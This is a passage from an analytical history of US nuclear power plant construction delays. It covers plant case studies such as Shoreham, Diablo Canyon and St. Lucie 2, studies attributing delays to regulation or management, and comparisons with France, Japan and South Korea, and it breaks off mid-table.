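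From then on, the plant's opening date depended on the evacuation dispute. The company proposed to have its own employees direct an evacuation, but a state court ruled in 1985 that a private company could not use police powers. The NRC let the plant run at up to 5 percent of full power, and the dispute continued for four years. In February 1989 the company agreed to close Shoreham in return for higher electricity rates. The NRC issued a full-power license two months later, but the company never used it.

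Utility directors were already familiar with the risk that Shoreham's owner ran. In a 1983 analysis quoted in the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992), Allison and Carnesale asked directors to consider the chance that a company would spend $2–3 billion over 12 to 14 years on a plant and then be unable to operate it.

### Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric received a permit for the first reactor at Diablo Canyon, on the central California coast, in April 1968. In 1971, oil company geologists published evidence of a fault a few miles offshore, later called the Hosgri fault. By the mid-1970s the U.S. Geological Survey had concluded that the fault could produce a magnitude 7.5 earthquake. The company had designed the plant for ground acceleration of 0.4 g, or four-tenths of the acceleration of gravity, but the NRC required it to show that the plant could withstand 0.75 g. The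 reactor was largely built by then, so the company had to strengthen finished structures, pipes and equipment.

A licensing board accepted the new earthquake design in September 1979, but the NRC did not issue a low-power license until September 22, 1981. The company had to meet the requirements that followed Three Mile Island, and opponents appealed the earthquake decision. Protesters were blockading the site when the NRC issued the license, and police arrested about 1,900 people over two weeks.

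During the blockade, one of the company's engineers found that the designers had mistakenly used a diagram of one reactor to calculate earthquake loads on some of the supports in the other, which was partly its mirror image. The NRC suspended the license in November 1981 and ordered an independent check of the design, which found more errors. The company could not load fuel until November 1983. A federal appeals court then delayed the full-power license for about ten weeks in 1984, and the plant entered commercial operation in May 1985.

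The delay caused by the fault is hard to classify. Regulators imposed the new standard, but did so because of a real danger that the company and the AEC had missed when they chose the site. Most of the extra years went into redesign and physical work. The wait between September 1979 and September 1981 was mainly institutional, meaning time spent waiting for permission, litigation, finance or agreement. The next two years went to correcting the company's own mistakes.

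### Zimmer and Watts Bar

Cincinnati Gas and Electric and its partners received a construction permit for the Zimmer plant in October 1972. By 1982 they estimated that it was about 97 percent complete. Workers and a private investigator had complained of bad welds, missing records and pressure on inspectors. In 1981 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for failures in quality assurance, the system of checks and records that shows whether a plant matches its design. In November 1982 the NRC ordered the company to stop all safety-related construction.

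The company then had to show which parts of the plant were good. Any weld without a reliable record needed another inspection, and many of these welds were now behind walls or other equipment. A new contractor, Bechtel, estimated in 1983 that finishing the plant would cost at least another $1.5 billion, nearly as much as the owners had already spent. In January 1984 the owners decided to convert it to burn coal, and the coal plant opened in 1991. The NRC's order accounts for the last 14 months before that decision, but the underlying cause was ten years of poorly controlled work.

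Watts Bar 1 had the longest history of the six. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, received its permit in January 1973 and told the NRC in early 1985 that the plant was essentially ready to operate. Employees then raised thousands of concerns about TVA's nuclear program, many of them about welding and inspection records at Watts Bar. TVA postponed licensing and began checking the work.

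TVA also had less reason to hurry than in 1973. Electricity demand had grown more slowly than expected, and TVA had canceled eight other reactors between 1982 and 1984. All five of its operating reactors shut down in 1985 because of safety and management problems, and it gave priority to restarting some of them. In December 1990 TVA stopped construction at Watts Bar for almost a year because crews were still making mistakes. TVA loaded fuel there in November 1995. The NRC would not have licensed the plant in its 1985 condition, but TVA chose how quickly to repair it.

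### Which months were institutional

The next table divides each plant's time since its construction permit. The figures are approximate, because waiting and repair often overlapped.

| Plant | Mostly waiting for permission, courts or agreement (months) | Mostly building, testing and repair (months) | What the division leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabrook 1 | 48 | 121 | Shortage of cash slowed the building |
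| Shoreham | 50 | 140 | The owner ran low-power tests during the wait |
| Diablo Canyon 1 | 27 | 177 | Some of the wait went to post-accident changes |
| Zimmer | 14 | 121 | The NRC's order followed from bad work |
| Watts Bar 1 | Few | Nearly 280 | The owner had little need for speed |
| St. Lucie 2 | At most 5 | At least 70 | The owner's planned fuel-loading date is uncertain |

Lawsuits and contested hearings determined the finishing date at Seabrook and Shoreham, and delayed Diablo Canyon by about ten weeks in 1984. The decisive opponents at Seabrook and Shoreham were a state and a county whose cooperation the emergency planning rule assumed. GAO's *Reviving the Nuclear Option* (1989) cites both plants as recent cases in which state and local organizations had delayed the start-up of a completed reactor. Private intervenors took part in many more cases but had no comparable power.

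The Heritage Foundation reports that opponents challenged 73 percent of the license applications filed between 1970 and 1972. But a challenge did not necessarily delay a plant by much. Contested permit reviews averaged only about five months longer than uncontested ones, and hearings on operating licenses could run during construction.

Environmental Law Reporter (1981), a legal journal, argued that efforts to speed up licensing by restricting intervenors had failed partly because they did not address construction problems, supply shortages and slow bureaucracy. The six histories support this view for most plants. They also show why utilities feared intervention so much. It could hold up a finished plant, when delay was most expensive.

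Intervenors could also be right about construction. In January 1984 a licensing board refused to license the Byron plant in Illinois because of weaknesses in its quality assurance, which local groups had contested. It was the first outright refusal of an operating license. After further inspections and hearings, the board approved the plant that October. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that nobody had acted on Byron's problems until its two reactors were nearly complete.

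### St. Lucie 2

Florida Power and Light built St. Lucie 2 in 75 months under the same federal rules as the other five. Getting the permit had been slow, though, and the plant began commercial operation about ten years after the company applied in 1973.

The best account of how the company did it is Altman, Ankrum and Brach's *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (1984), an NRC staff study for Congress usually known as NUREG-1055. St. Lucie 2 was very similar to St. Lucie 1, which the company had finished in 1976, so most of the design existed before work began. The company and its architect-engineer, Ebasco, moved experienced people from one reactor to the next. A nine-month licensing delay gave them time to plan the work in detail and order equipment early.

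During that delay the company also decided to manage construction itself, with a combined team of its own and Ebasco's staff. It had let contractors manage construction of its first two reactors and had taken a larger part in St. Lucie 1, so it had spent several years learning the role. The team kept engineering ahead of construction and brought in the plant's startup staff early. Quality control inspectors worked within the construction organization, and a separate group checked their work. This arrangement reduced friction between inspectors and crews. The company kept engineers in Bethesda, Maryland, near the NRC's offices, to answer questions during licensing.

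In September 1979, Hurricane David knocked over a 150-ton derrick, which badly damaged the reactor's auxiliary building. *The Lesson of St. Lucie* (2025), a paper by the consultancy Teneo, describes the recovery. Engineers marked all the damage on the drawings, worked out repairs and rushed orders for replacement equipment. Crews worked overtime, and work elsewhere on the site kept to its schedule. The repairs threatened to delay the plant by 13 weeks, but the team had made up the time by November 1980.

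Teneo credits an owner that accepted the risk and a team that did not argue about blame. This is plausible, but the firm is also promoting that kind of arrangement for new plants. Teneo also writes that the team loaded fuel on schedule in November 1982, which cannot be right because the NRC did not issue the operating license until April 1983. November was probably the planned date, which would make fuel loading about five months late.

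Altman and colleagues noted that St. Lucie 2 took only a little longer to build than a coal plant, and took this as evidence that the regulatory process may not be what delayed so many other nuclear plants. The comparison with those plants is strong because they faced the same rules, but St. Lucie 2 also had favorable timing. It was only 26 percent complete when the hurricane hit, about five months after Three Mile Island, so it escaped much of the rework that the new requirements caused at plants nearer completion, even well-managed ones.

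### Why the NRC's study blamed managers

Congress ordered the study after serious design or construction problems were found at Marble Hill in Indiana, Midland, Zimmer, South Texas and Diablo Canyon. The staff wanted to know why these plants had such problems when others did not. They and their contractors did case studies of Marble Hill, South Texas and Diablo Canyon, and did the same for three plants without major quality problems: Vogtle in Georgia, Palo Verde in Arizona and St. Lucie 2. For Zimmer they used an outside firm's review, and they looked at Midland more briefly.

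| Plant | Owner's earlier nuclear experience | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Marble Hill | None | The owner managed construction itself; the civil contractor was new to nuclear work |
| South Texas | None | One firm designed, managed and built the plant, but had only been a builder on earlier nuclear projects |
| Zimmer | None | An experienced designer, with a construction manager and builder new to commercial nuclear plants |
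| Diablo Canyon | One small turnkey plant | The owner designed the plant and managed construction |
| Midland | Two plants, both run by Bechtel | Bechtel again, with the owner taking a larger role than before |
| Vogtle | Two reactors | The owner managed construction, with experienced contractors |
| Palo Verde | None | Bechtel in all the main roles, overseen by experienced people the owner had hired |
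| St. Lucie 2 | Three reactors | The owner and Ebasco as one team |

Altman and colleagues concluded that the problems arose mainly because utility managers failed to control their projects. Several had built coal plants successfully and ran their nuclear projects the same way, with too few staff at the site and fixed-price contracts that rewarded speed and low cost. One chief executive had called his company's first reactor "just another tea kettle". Some managers treated quality assurance as paperwork. At one project, senior managers had been told that the head of quality assurance might try to expand his department to gain influence, and they repeatedly refused his requests for inspectors that the project turned out to need.

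By the early 1970s, the boom in orders had left too few experienced people for all the new projects. According to the study, a new owner could hire an established firm and get its fourth- or fifth-best team, or hire the best team of a firm that had never done the job. The study found poor workmanship at some plants but described it as a symptom of other problems, since even good welders could not do good work if tools were missing, drawings kept changing or an inspector did not arrive.

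The evidence on experience is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Midland's owner and contractor had both worked on reactors before, and the plant still had serious problems. Diablo Canyon's owner was new to designing a large reactor, but the study attributed the errors to weak oversight during heavy design changes, not to inexperience. Palo Verde's owner had never built a reactor but did well by hiring people who had. It then put a manager with only fossil-fuel experience in charge of operations, ran into trouble during start-up, and faced fines from the NRC. These cases suggest that the experience of the people in key jobs mattered more than the company's own.

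The study also blamed the NRC. Its permit reviews had examined designs, earthquake risks and finances but not whether the applicant could manage the job. Inspectors visited building sites only occasionally and concentrated on paperwork, and their findings often stayed in separate reports that nobody combined. The agency acted more slowly on construction faults than on faults at operating plants because a plant without fuel posed no immediate danger, and it expected final testing to catch anything serious. As a result, the worst problems came to light when correcting them was most expensive.

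The staff chose the plants by their reputation for quality and then looked for differences between them, which makes it easy to find bad management wherever things had gone badly. With only three successful plants, they could not measure how much experience mattered. They studied the quality of the work and did not calculate how many months poor management had added to any schedule. They also worked for the regulator, although they criticized their own agency at length. The National Research Council reports that in 1989 John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, also named bad management among the main reasons that utilities had stopped choosing nuclear power, along with weak demand, rising costs and public opposition.

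### The case against changing rules

Many in the industry thought that the NRC had made good quality control much harder. An inspector compares finished work with a requirement, so if the requirement changes, work that passed one year may fail the next. The NRC's archive summarizes one reply to the study in *Forwards comments on NUREG-1055 re improving quality & QA in design* (2024). The writer asked the NRC and architect-engineers to define stable acceptance criteria before construction started.

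The Office of Technology Assessment heard the same complaint. Designers had to follow the NRC's regulations, more than 150 regulatory guides, and over 5,000 voluntary codes and standards that inspectors might apply. Inspectors often interpreted these requirements as strictly as possible. For example, the width of a fillet weld, which joins two pieces of metal at an angle, varies along its length. Designers allow for this by specifying an average width, but an inspector might reject a sound weld because it was slightly too narrow at one point. Workers then had to repair the weld and record the repair, with no clear gain in safety.

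The NRC's rules let it order a backfit, a change to an approved design or a finished part, if the change would add substantial protection that public safety required. But the agency had never formally used this rule. It instead changed its requirements through bulletins, guides and informal meetings, so owners had no standard procedure for disputing whether a change was worth its cost.

Altman and colleagues accepted part of this argument. They wrote that even an otherwise adequate management could be "overwhelmed and demoralized" by the growing number of changes that the NRC had failed to foresee. They also thought that fewer design changes during construction would improve quality, and that more detailed rules would not have helped any of the five troubled plants. But some senior managers at the successful utilities told them that the industry's problems came mostly from management, not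 regulation.

Nuclear critics gave the Office of Technology Assessment another explanation for the changes: an immature technology, rapid growth in reactor size, and utilities that began building before they had finished designing. This fits Diablo Canyon, where the company began building before anyone had identified the site's main earthquake risk. It also fits St. Lucie 2, whose owner faced the same new rules but had most of its drawings ready and a similar reactor already running next door. Few other owners could have done the same in the early 1970s, because they had no finished plant of their own to repeat.

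## 1981 to 2026: studies that tried to say what caused the longer building times

The plant histories show that changing rules, weak management, scarce money and local opposition all delayed reactors, but they don't show how many months each cause added across the industry. From 1981 on, several analysts tried to estimate this, most of them by comparing dozens of plants. They generally agree that regulation mattered, but none measured its share of the extra building time. The 2026 study that comes closest to giving a figure assumed the most important part of that figure instead of measuring it.

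### Komanoff and the growth of the industry

Charles Komanoff, an energy consultant in New York, published *Power Plant Cost Escalation* in 1981. The book is mainly about cost but also covers building times. He removed interest and inflation from the costs of 46 reactors, then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor while the others stay the same.

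Nobody had a good direct measure of regulation, so Komanoff used the growth of the nuclear sector as a stand-in. He reasoned that regulators had to make each reactor safer as the number of reactors grew, or the country's total risk of an accident would grow too. More reactors also meant more operating experience, which exposed more faults to correct.

The costs he assembled rose steeply well before Three Mile Island. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, the OTA chapter that draws on his work, plants with construction permits from around 1967 cost $400 to $500 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars. Those with permits from 1970 and 1971 cost $900 to $1,300 and were generally finished between 1976 and 1978.

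Komanoff also found that experience shortened construction. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports Komanoff's finding that cost and construction time both fell by 7 percent each time an architect-engineer doubled the number of plants it had built. At that rate, a firm's eighth plant would take about 20 percent less time than its first.

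The weak point is the use of the nuclear sector's size to represent regulation. As the sector grew each year, more projects competed for the same experienced engineers and welders, so the regression also picks up the effects of shortages of these workers. The sample's cut-off is also a problem. All 46 reactors were running by 1980, so one with a permit from January 1973 could be included only if its owner had finished it within eight years.

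Komanoff's later work on 32 plants due between 1983 and 1987 complicates his explanation. Their expected costs ranged from $840 to $3,540 per kilowatt, and the plants due last were not expected to cost more than those due first. Owners usually underestimated the cost of unfinished plants, so the later plants may in fact have cost more. But the general growth of regulation cannot be the only cause of a fourfold range among plants due within a few years of each other. For example, expected cost was 8 to 10 percent lower for each plant site the utility had already developed.

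### The Electric Power Research Institute's study

The Electric Power Research Institute's work on deliberate delays was part of a two-year study of building times by Applied Decision Analysis, a California consultancy. The results appeared in a 1983 report and in *Nuclear construction lead times*, a 1985 article in the *Energy Journal*. According to the article's abstract, average lead times were falling, but the underlying trend due to regulation would probably outweigh the effects of learning unless the regulatory process changed.

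These two claims are hard to reconcile. They could both be true if owners who started in the mid-1970s had learned to plan around the new rules, and the analysts expected further rules to cancel that gain. The first claim also depends on how long unfinished plants would take to finish. The OTA grouped the 1983 results by construction permit date and measured the time from permit to commercial operation.

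| Permits issued | Average time (months) | Range (months) | Owners' deliberate delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–71 | Rose from about 60 to about 80 | Not given | Not separated |
| 1971–74 | About 120 | 100–160 | Plants with significant delays took about 10 months longer than the others |
| 1975–77 | About 100 | 65–120 | Plants without them took 10 to 15 months less than the average |

The apparent improvement is in the last row, where many of the figures were forecasts. The analysts had adjusted them for owners' optimism, but not by enough. Clinton 1 and Seabrook 1, both permitted in 1976, took 141 and 169 months, well above the top of the range. The OTA had warned that the number of plants was small and that the slower ones might slip further. St. Lucie 2 took 75 months, so some owners did build faster, but the group's average of 100 months was probably too low.

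The OTA suggested that the 1971–74 group had suffered most because regulation became much more complex before builders had learned to plan for it. It named the Calvert Cliffs ruling, the rules that followed the Browns Ferry fire, and Three Mile Island. It also mentioned incomplete designs and inexperienced supervisors, which it linked to the industry's rapid growth. Calvert Cliffs fits this argument poorly because the ruling came in 1971, not in 1974 as the OTA stated, and mainly affected the wait for a permit, which is not part of the 120 months.

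### What the Energy Information Administration's regressions found

The Energy Information Administration's 1986 report ran regressions on 70 reactors that were due to be running by the end of 1985. It counted construction time from the start of site preparation to commercial operation. The agency tested whether construction time varied with the reactor's size, its region, the date work began, the type of cooling, whether it was the first unit on its site, the builder's experience, and whether the utility managed construction itself.

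| Factor | Change in construction time, other factors equal |
|---|---|
| Reactor 25 percent larger | 18 percent longer |
| Work begun a year later, all plants | About 1.5 percent longer, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |
| Work begun a year later, before 1972 | About 7 percent longer |
| Work begun a year later, from 1972 on | About 7 percent shorter |
| Region, cooling towers, first unit on site | No reliable effect |
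| Builder's experience, utility as its own manager | No reliable effect |

The agency's summary gives 3 percent a year for plants begun before 1972, but the coefficient in its detailed results works out to about 7 percent. Elsewhere, the report gives 3 percent as the yearly increase in the construction times that owners planned, and the figure in the summary may have been copied from there by mistake.

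The fall after 1972 is doubtful because this sample has the same kind of cut-off as the agency's averages. The longest construction time it could include fell from 168 months for a plant begun at the start of 1972 to 132 months for one begun at the start of 1975. This limit fell by 7 to 9 percent with each later year, about the size of the measured decline. The cut-off would not have excluded plants that were built quickly, so it may not explain the whole decline, but it could explain much of it.

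The agency recognized the problem and also ran the analysis with plants due by the end of 1986 added. Building times still rose and then fell, but the overall effect of a later start became statistically significant. The agency suggested that times fell because the sample had too many "good" units or because the industry had learned to handle the regulatory process.

Reactor size was the only factor with a reliable effect across the whole sample. Ehrlich's averages for the CBO are 764 megawatts for reactors with 1967 permits and 1,069 megawatts for those with 1974 permits. Based on the agency's result, an increase of that size would make construction take about 28 percent longer. The 1966–67 plants took an average of 91 months to build, so the predicted increase is about 25 months, or three-fifths of the 41-month rise in average construction time between those plants and the ones begun in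 1974–75.

The agency thought the extra concrete and steel might not explain all of the 25 months, because large projects might also be harder to manage, attract more regulatory scrutiny, or be more tempting to postpone when a utility had spare capacity. It could not test the last possibility because it could not get data on expected demand for all the plants. The construction times that owners planned when work began were no longer for large plants than for small ones.

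The regression accounted for only about 30 percent of the variation in construction time. Most of the difference between plants came from factors the agency had not measured, such as the quality of management, how far along a plant was when a new rule reached it, or how much cash the owner had.

The agency explained cost much better than construction time. A second regression, on 67 of the plants, accounted for 83 percent of the variation in overnight cost. Other things equal, plants cost about 9 percent more for each year later that they were started, and each 1 percent increase in construction time was associated with a 1.2 percent increase in cost. The agency warned that speeding up a project would not by itself make it cheaper, because long construction times reflected causes it could not measure, including design changes, idle crews and poor morale.

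Utilities that managed their own construction had overnight costs about 35 percent lower than utilities that hired outside managers, but they did not build faster. The saving came mainly from two companies, Duke Power and Commonwealth Edison. The NRC's study of quality problems had praised owners who took charge, but the agency's figures contain no evidence that doing so generally shortened construction.

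### Why date, rules and experience could not be separated

The number of rules and the number of reactors the industry had built both grew almost every year from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, so both were closely correlated with the date and with each other. Regression can separate the effects of two causes only when they vary somewhat independently, and these hardly did.

In an invented example, the regulator issues 10 new rules a year, the industry finishes 5 reactors a year, and the average construction time rises by 4 months a year. An analyst could conclude that each rule adds 0.4 months and that experience makes no difference. But the data would fit equally well if each rule added 0.7 months and each finished reactor saved 0.6, since 7 months minus 3 is also 4. Each rule adds nearly twice as much time in the second explanation, yet both predict the same construction times every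 year, so data from more plants that followed the same pattern could not show which is right.

The Energy Information Administration tried two measures from earlier work, a weighted count of regulations and the industry's total reactor capacity. Neither predicted costs or construction times better than the starting date did, so the agency used the date. Its estimate combines the delay from new rules, the time saved by experience and the effect of the general decline in construction productivity during the 1970s. The estimate understates the delay from rules if the industry was learning, and overstates that delay if productivity was falling for unrelated reasons.

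The effect of individual firms' experience was easier to separate, because by any given year some firms had built many reactors and others none. The agency measured experience in three ways, including the number of reactors a firm had finished, and found no reliable effect on construction time. Using the architect-engineer's experience instead of the builder's made little difference. These results conflict with Komanoff's 7 percent per doubling, and neither sample is large enough to show which is right.

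Rules also changed while plants were under construction, which a plant's starting date does not capture. A plant slowed by its utility's own mistakes was exposed to more new rules, which could delay it further, and a statistical comparison cannot show which delay came first. The agency concluded that it could not separate the effects of managers from those of regulators, and that doing so would require detailed histories of each plant's design changes and rework.

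### Two plants under the same rules

Another approach is to compare plants from the same year, which faced the same rules. Engineers at United Engineers & Constructors made this possible with the Energy Economic Data Base, a set of detailed cost models they prepared for the Department of Energy. Their 1987 update described two versions of a 1,144-megawatt reactor entering service that year. The figures come from Forsyth and colleagues.

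| | "Better experience" plant | "Median experience" plant |
|---|---|---|
| Construction time | 72 months | 98 months |
| Overnight cost (1987 dollars) | $1.456 billion | $2.529 billion |

The median plant took 36 percent longer and cost 74 percent more than the better one. The rules in force in 1987 cannot explain the difference, because they applied to both. Both plants are hypothetical, and the engineers modeled the better one on a small group of single-reactor plants with the lowest construction costs, so some of its advantage may come from an easy site or good luck. The two durations presumably run between the same events, so they can be compared with each other, but not necessarily with the 132 months that the Energy Information Administration counted from site preparation.

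Regulation could still have contributed to the 26-month gap, because the same new rule caused a longer delay at a plant with most of its pipes in place than at one where crews had barely started. Luck and foresight both affected how far along a plant was when a rule arrived.

The comparison also leaves out whatever time the rules added to both plants. St. Lucie 2, a well-run project, gives a rough idea of that amount. It took 75 months from permit to commercial operation, while plants with 1966 permits averaged about 60. Some of the roughly 15 extra months was due to its size, and one plant is weak evidence.

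### Indirect costs and labor productivity

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, used the same database to study what the money was spent on. According to Forsyth and colleagues, indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the rise in construction cost between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs are those not tied to a particular part of the plant, such as engineering, purchasing, site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes.

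The database's compilers attributed most of the increase to "accountability type requirements", which included regulatory reviews, design checks, written procedures, equipment tests and inspections. That supports the view that regulation made plants expensive, although a careful owner would have done some of this checking anyway. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety regulation was only part of the reason.

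They also found that labor productivity on nuclear projects had kept falling, and faster than in American construction generally. Design changes imposed during construction or starting work with an unfinished design could explain the faster decline, but a national decline in construction skills cannot.

These findings are about costs, which don't convert easily into construction time. Site supervisors' salaries are an indirect cost, and an owner whose plant takes two extra years to build pays them for two more years, whether a new rule, a strike or a shortage of cash caused the delay. Some of the rise in indirect costs is therefore a result of slow construction, not a cause of it. An owner can also make up for low productivity by hiring more workers, which raises the cost without necessarily delaying the plant.

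### Dividing up the 26 months

Forsyth and colleagues, at MIT, two US national laboratories and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tried to determine who caused the gap in building time between the better and median plants. They wanted to show how construction contracts can punish firms for other firms' mistakes. Regulation was a side issue, but theirs is the only one of these studies that attributes a specific number of months to the regulator.

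They first divided the gap by cause, using equations that Idaho National Laboratory had developed for estimating reactor costs. One equation gives the construction time of a troubled project as a multiple of the normal time:

multiple = 0.3 × (rework factor ÷ productivity) + 0.7

A rework factor of 1.327 means crews do 32.7 percent more work than the plant should need, and a productivity of 0.75 means they get three-quarters as much done per hour. Together, these values multiply the 72-month building time by 1.23, to about 88.6 months, which accounts for 16.6 of the 26 extra months. The researchers attributed the remaining 9.4 to late equipment.

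| Cause | Months | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Late equipment | 9.4 | Assumed: whatever the other two causes left over |
| Low productivity | 8.4 | Assumed: a 25 percent loss, based on the Vogtle 3 and 4 project in Georgia in 2020–21 |
| Rework | 8.2 | Calculated: the amount needed to make the model's cost match the median plant's |

They then divided responsibility for each cause among the parties. For productivity, they had some evidence from a 1980 survey, in which workers at 11 nuclear projects estimated that they lost 24.1 hours a week, including 2.6 spent waiting for inspections. The researchers thought that either the regulator or the project's managers could have caused that waiting, and divided it roughly equally between them. For rework, they chose scores for the skill of the designers and builders, calculated how much rework those scores implied, and attributed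 the rest to unfinished designs. They held the regulator responsible for all of that remainder because the NRC had often required design changes in that period.

| Party | Months | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment suppliers | 10.4 | 40.1% |
| Designers and managers | 7.2 | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 5.0 | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 3.4 | 13.0% |

About 3.0 of the regulator's 3.4 months come from the assumption about unfinished designs, and the other 0.4 from inspections. If the designers were to blame for starting work too early, the regulator's share would fall to 0.4 months. If the regulator had caused all the rework, its share would rise to about 8.6 months, a third of the gap. Forsyth and colleagues acknowledge that designers were probably responsible for some of the rework from unfinished designs, and they describe the exercise as a stylized scenario.

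The suppliers' large share is even less certain. The model attributes to late equipment whatever delay the other two causes don't explain. Forsyth and colleagues left out political and legal delays, and the model doesn't account for owners who slowed projects to save cash, so it counts any months the median plant lost to these causes as supplier delays.

The regulator's 13 percent is also a share of the difference between two plants built under the same rules, not of the increase in building times since the 1960s. Quoting it as regulation's share of the long slowdown leaves out the time those rules added to the 72-month plant.

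### Cohen's case against the regulators

Bernard Cohen, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, blamed regulation for nearly all of the slowdown in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He compared it to a ratchet wrench, which moves back and forth but only tightens the bolt. He said regulators kept adding requirements and applied them to plants already under construction, so crews had to rebuild finished work while interest and inflation added to the cost. He estimated that a project took 7 years in total in 1971 and 12 in 1980. By his estimate, the delay roughly doubled the cost of a plant and extra labor and materials doubled it again, so regulation quadrupled the cost, apart from inflation. He doubted that it had made plants much safer.

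Several of the findings above support him. Productivity fell faster on nuclear sites than elsewhere, and the database's compilers linked most of the rise in costs to inspection and documentation. His best evidence on time is that coal plant construction times barely increased during the same slump.

The main objection is that Cohen attributed the whole increase to regulation. Ehrlich had traced 12 of the average 26 months of delay after the permit to lower demand and scarce money. That count is flawed and probably understates the effect of regulation, but Cohen could be right about building times only if it were almost entirely wrong. The gap between the better and median plants is also hard to explain if regulation alone determined building times.

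Cohen's account of cost is partly right, but figures from the Energy Information Administration suggest that longer building times raised the cost much less than Cohen thought, and additional work raised it more. The agency also found that real cost, including financing, had roughly quadrupled, from about $700 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. But it attributed three-quarters of the increase to more labor, materials and equipment, and only a quarter to interest and rising prices during construction. Interest rates were below inflation in five of the years from 1971 to 1981, which made long delays less expensive.

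Defenders of the regulator also argue that many of the new rules were necessary, since the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island exposed real faults. This answers Cohen's complaint about safety but not his claim about delay, because a necessary rule can delay a plant as long as an unnecessary one. Cohen makes a good case that changing rules were a large cause of the extra time spent on building sites, but he has much weaker evidence that they caused the delays when owners chose to wait.

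| Study | What it can attribute to regulation | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Komanoff, 1981 | Rising costs as the industry grew, if growth is a fair stand-in for stricter rules | Any effect separate from shortages of skilled people; most effects of Three Mile Island |
| *Nuclear construction lead times*, 1985 | A judgment that the regulatory trend would outweigh learning | A firm trend in building times, since many plants were unfinished |
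| *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, 1984 | A plausible reason why plants with 1971–74 permits were slowest | The months due to rules as opposed to rapid growth and inexperience |
| Energy Information Administration, 1986 | The combined effect of rules, learning and productivity | Rules alone, or rules as opposed to management |
| Energy Economic Data Base, 1987 | Nothing directly; it shows a 26-month spread under the same rules | What the rules added to both plants |
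| Cohen, 1990 | A strong argument that changing rules caused rework | The whole increase in time, since he did not separate other causes |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020 | Part of the rise in cost, mostly through checking and paperwork | Months of delay |
| Forsyth and colleagues, 2026 | 3.4 of 26 months, almost all by assumption | The increase since the 1960s; legal and political delay |

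## The same kinds of reactor in France, Japan, South Korea and China

American studies could not separate the effects of new rules, larger reactors and experience because all three increased together. Other countries built closely related reactors under different institutions, so their building times offer a partial test. The French manufacturer Framatome built pressurized water reactors under license from Westinghouse, and Japanese firms held licenses from Westinghouse and General Electric. South Korea bought its first reactor from Westinghouse and later adapted a Combustion Engineering design. China's first large plant, Daya Bay, used French technology.

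Building times in this section run from the first major pour of concrete to the plant's first supply of power to the grid, unless stated otherwise. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, records both dates for each reactor. The averages below come from its *Average Construction Time Span*, with the number of reactors in parentheses.

| Connected to the grid | France (months) | Japan (months) | South Korea (months) | United States (months) |
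|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–76 | 69 (3) | 45 (9) | none | 71 (47) |
| 1977–82 | 64 (23) | 58 (12) | 61 (2) | 110 (18) |
| 1983–88 | 77 (26) | 47 (13) | 63 (6) | 138 (33) |
| 1989–94 | 95 (6) | 51 (12) | 64 (2) | 188 (6) |
| 1995–2000 | 126 (4) | 61 (4) | 57 (6) | 279 (1) |

French and American reactors took about the same time to build in the early 1970s. By 1983–88 the American average was almost twice the French one and three times the Japanese. Grouping reactors by connection date exaggerates the later American figures, but the gap was already wide in 1977–82. Many of the French reactors connected in 1983–88 were also under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and they still averaged 77 months.

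### France

France had a single buyer, the state-owned utility Électricité de France (EdF). In the early 1970s EdF switched from building gas-cooled reactors to pressurized water reactors, and after the oil price rise of 1973 it ordered long series of nearly identical units of about 900 megawatts. EdF did the architect-engineer's work itself, so the same organization carried drawings and experience from one site to the next. Pielke gives typical construction times of 65 to 90 months for this series, slightly longer than the IAEA's average of 64 for 1977–82, perhaps because he counts to a later event.

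*Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad*, another chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 report, describes how France licensed these plants. The government approved a site separately from the reactor, sometimes eight years before EdF applied for a construction license. By the early 1980s EdF held approved sites for every plant it planned to start before 1990. The public could intervene only at the site stage. The regulator and EdF then exchanged technical information without a hearing where opponents could question witnesses, and EdF received an operating license once the plant had passed its tests.

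The regulator also restricted backfits once it had approved a standard design. It required some changes after Three Mile Island, but applied each one to every plant of the same design, so EdF's engineers could design the change once and reuse it. American owners mostly had to redesign each plant separately.

Opponents held demonstrations, ran ecology candidates in elections and, in a few cases, bombed EdF's local information projects, but none of this slowed the program much. To encourage nearby residents to accept a plant, EdF cut their electricity bills by 15 percent and lent towns money for schools and housing.

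The OTA reported that a French plant needed about half as many work-hours per kilowatt as an American one. Much of the difference was in engineering done during construction, which took almost ten times as many hours in the United States as in any of the other countries compared. We would expect this if American engineers were still designing plants after crews had begun to build them. The hours are estimates from interviews with about 50 people in the industry, not payroll records.

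France slowed down too. EdF moved from 900-megawatt reactors to 1,300-megawatt ones, and then to four of about 1,450 megawatts, which it connected to the grid between 1996 and 1999. These last four took an average of 126 months to build, twice as long as the reactors of 1977–82. They had a new design and a new computerized control system, which EdF had to replace partway through construction. EdF also needed the power less. A government commission had estimated in the early 1980s that the plants already under way would meet most of the demand expected before 2000. EdF never faced American-style hearings in this period, so they cannot explain the slowdown.

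Flamanville 3, the next reactor France built, took even longer. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Global Nuclear Industry Performance*, it reached the grid in December 2024 after 204 months of construction, longer than Diablo Canyon 1 took from permit to commercial operation. Having a single buyer and a cooperative regulator did not make up for a larger, unfamiliar design, the EPR, and a workforce that had not built a reactor for years.

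### Japan, South Korea and China

The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2021) gives medians for more recent reactors. Its last column is headed 2016–20, but the number of reactors in it matches 2016–19.

| Connected to the grid | Japan (months) | South Korea (months) | China (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
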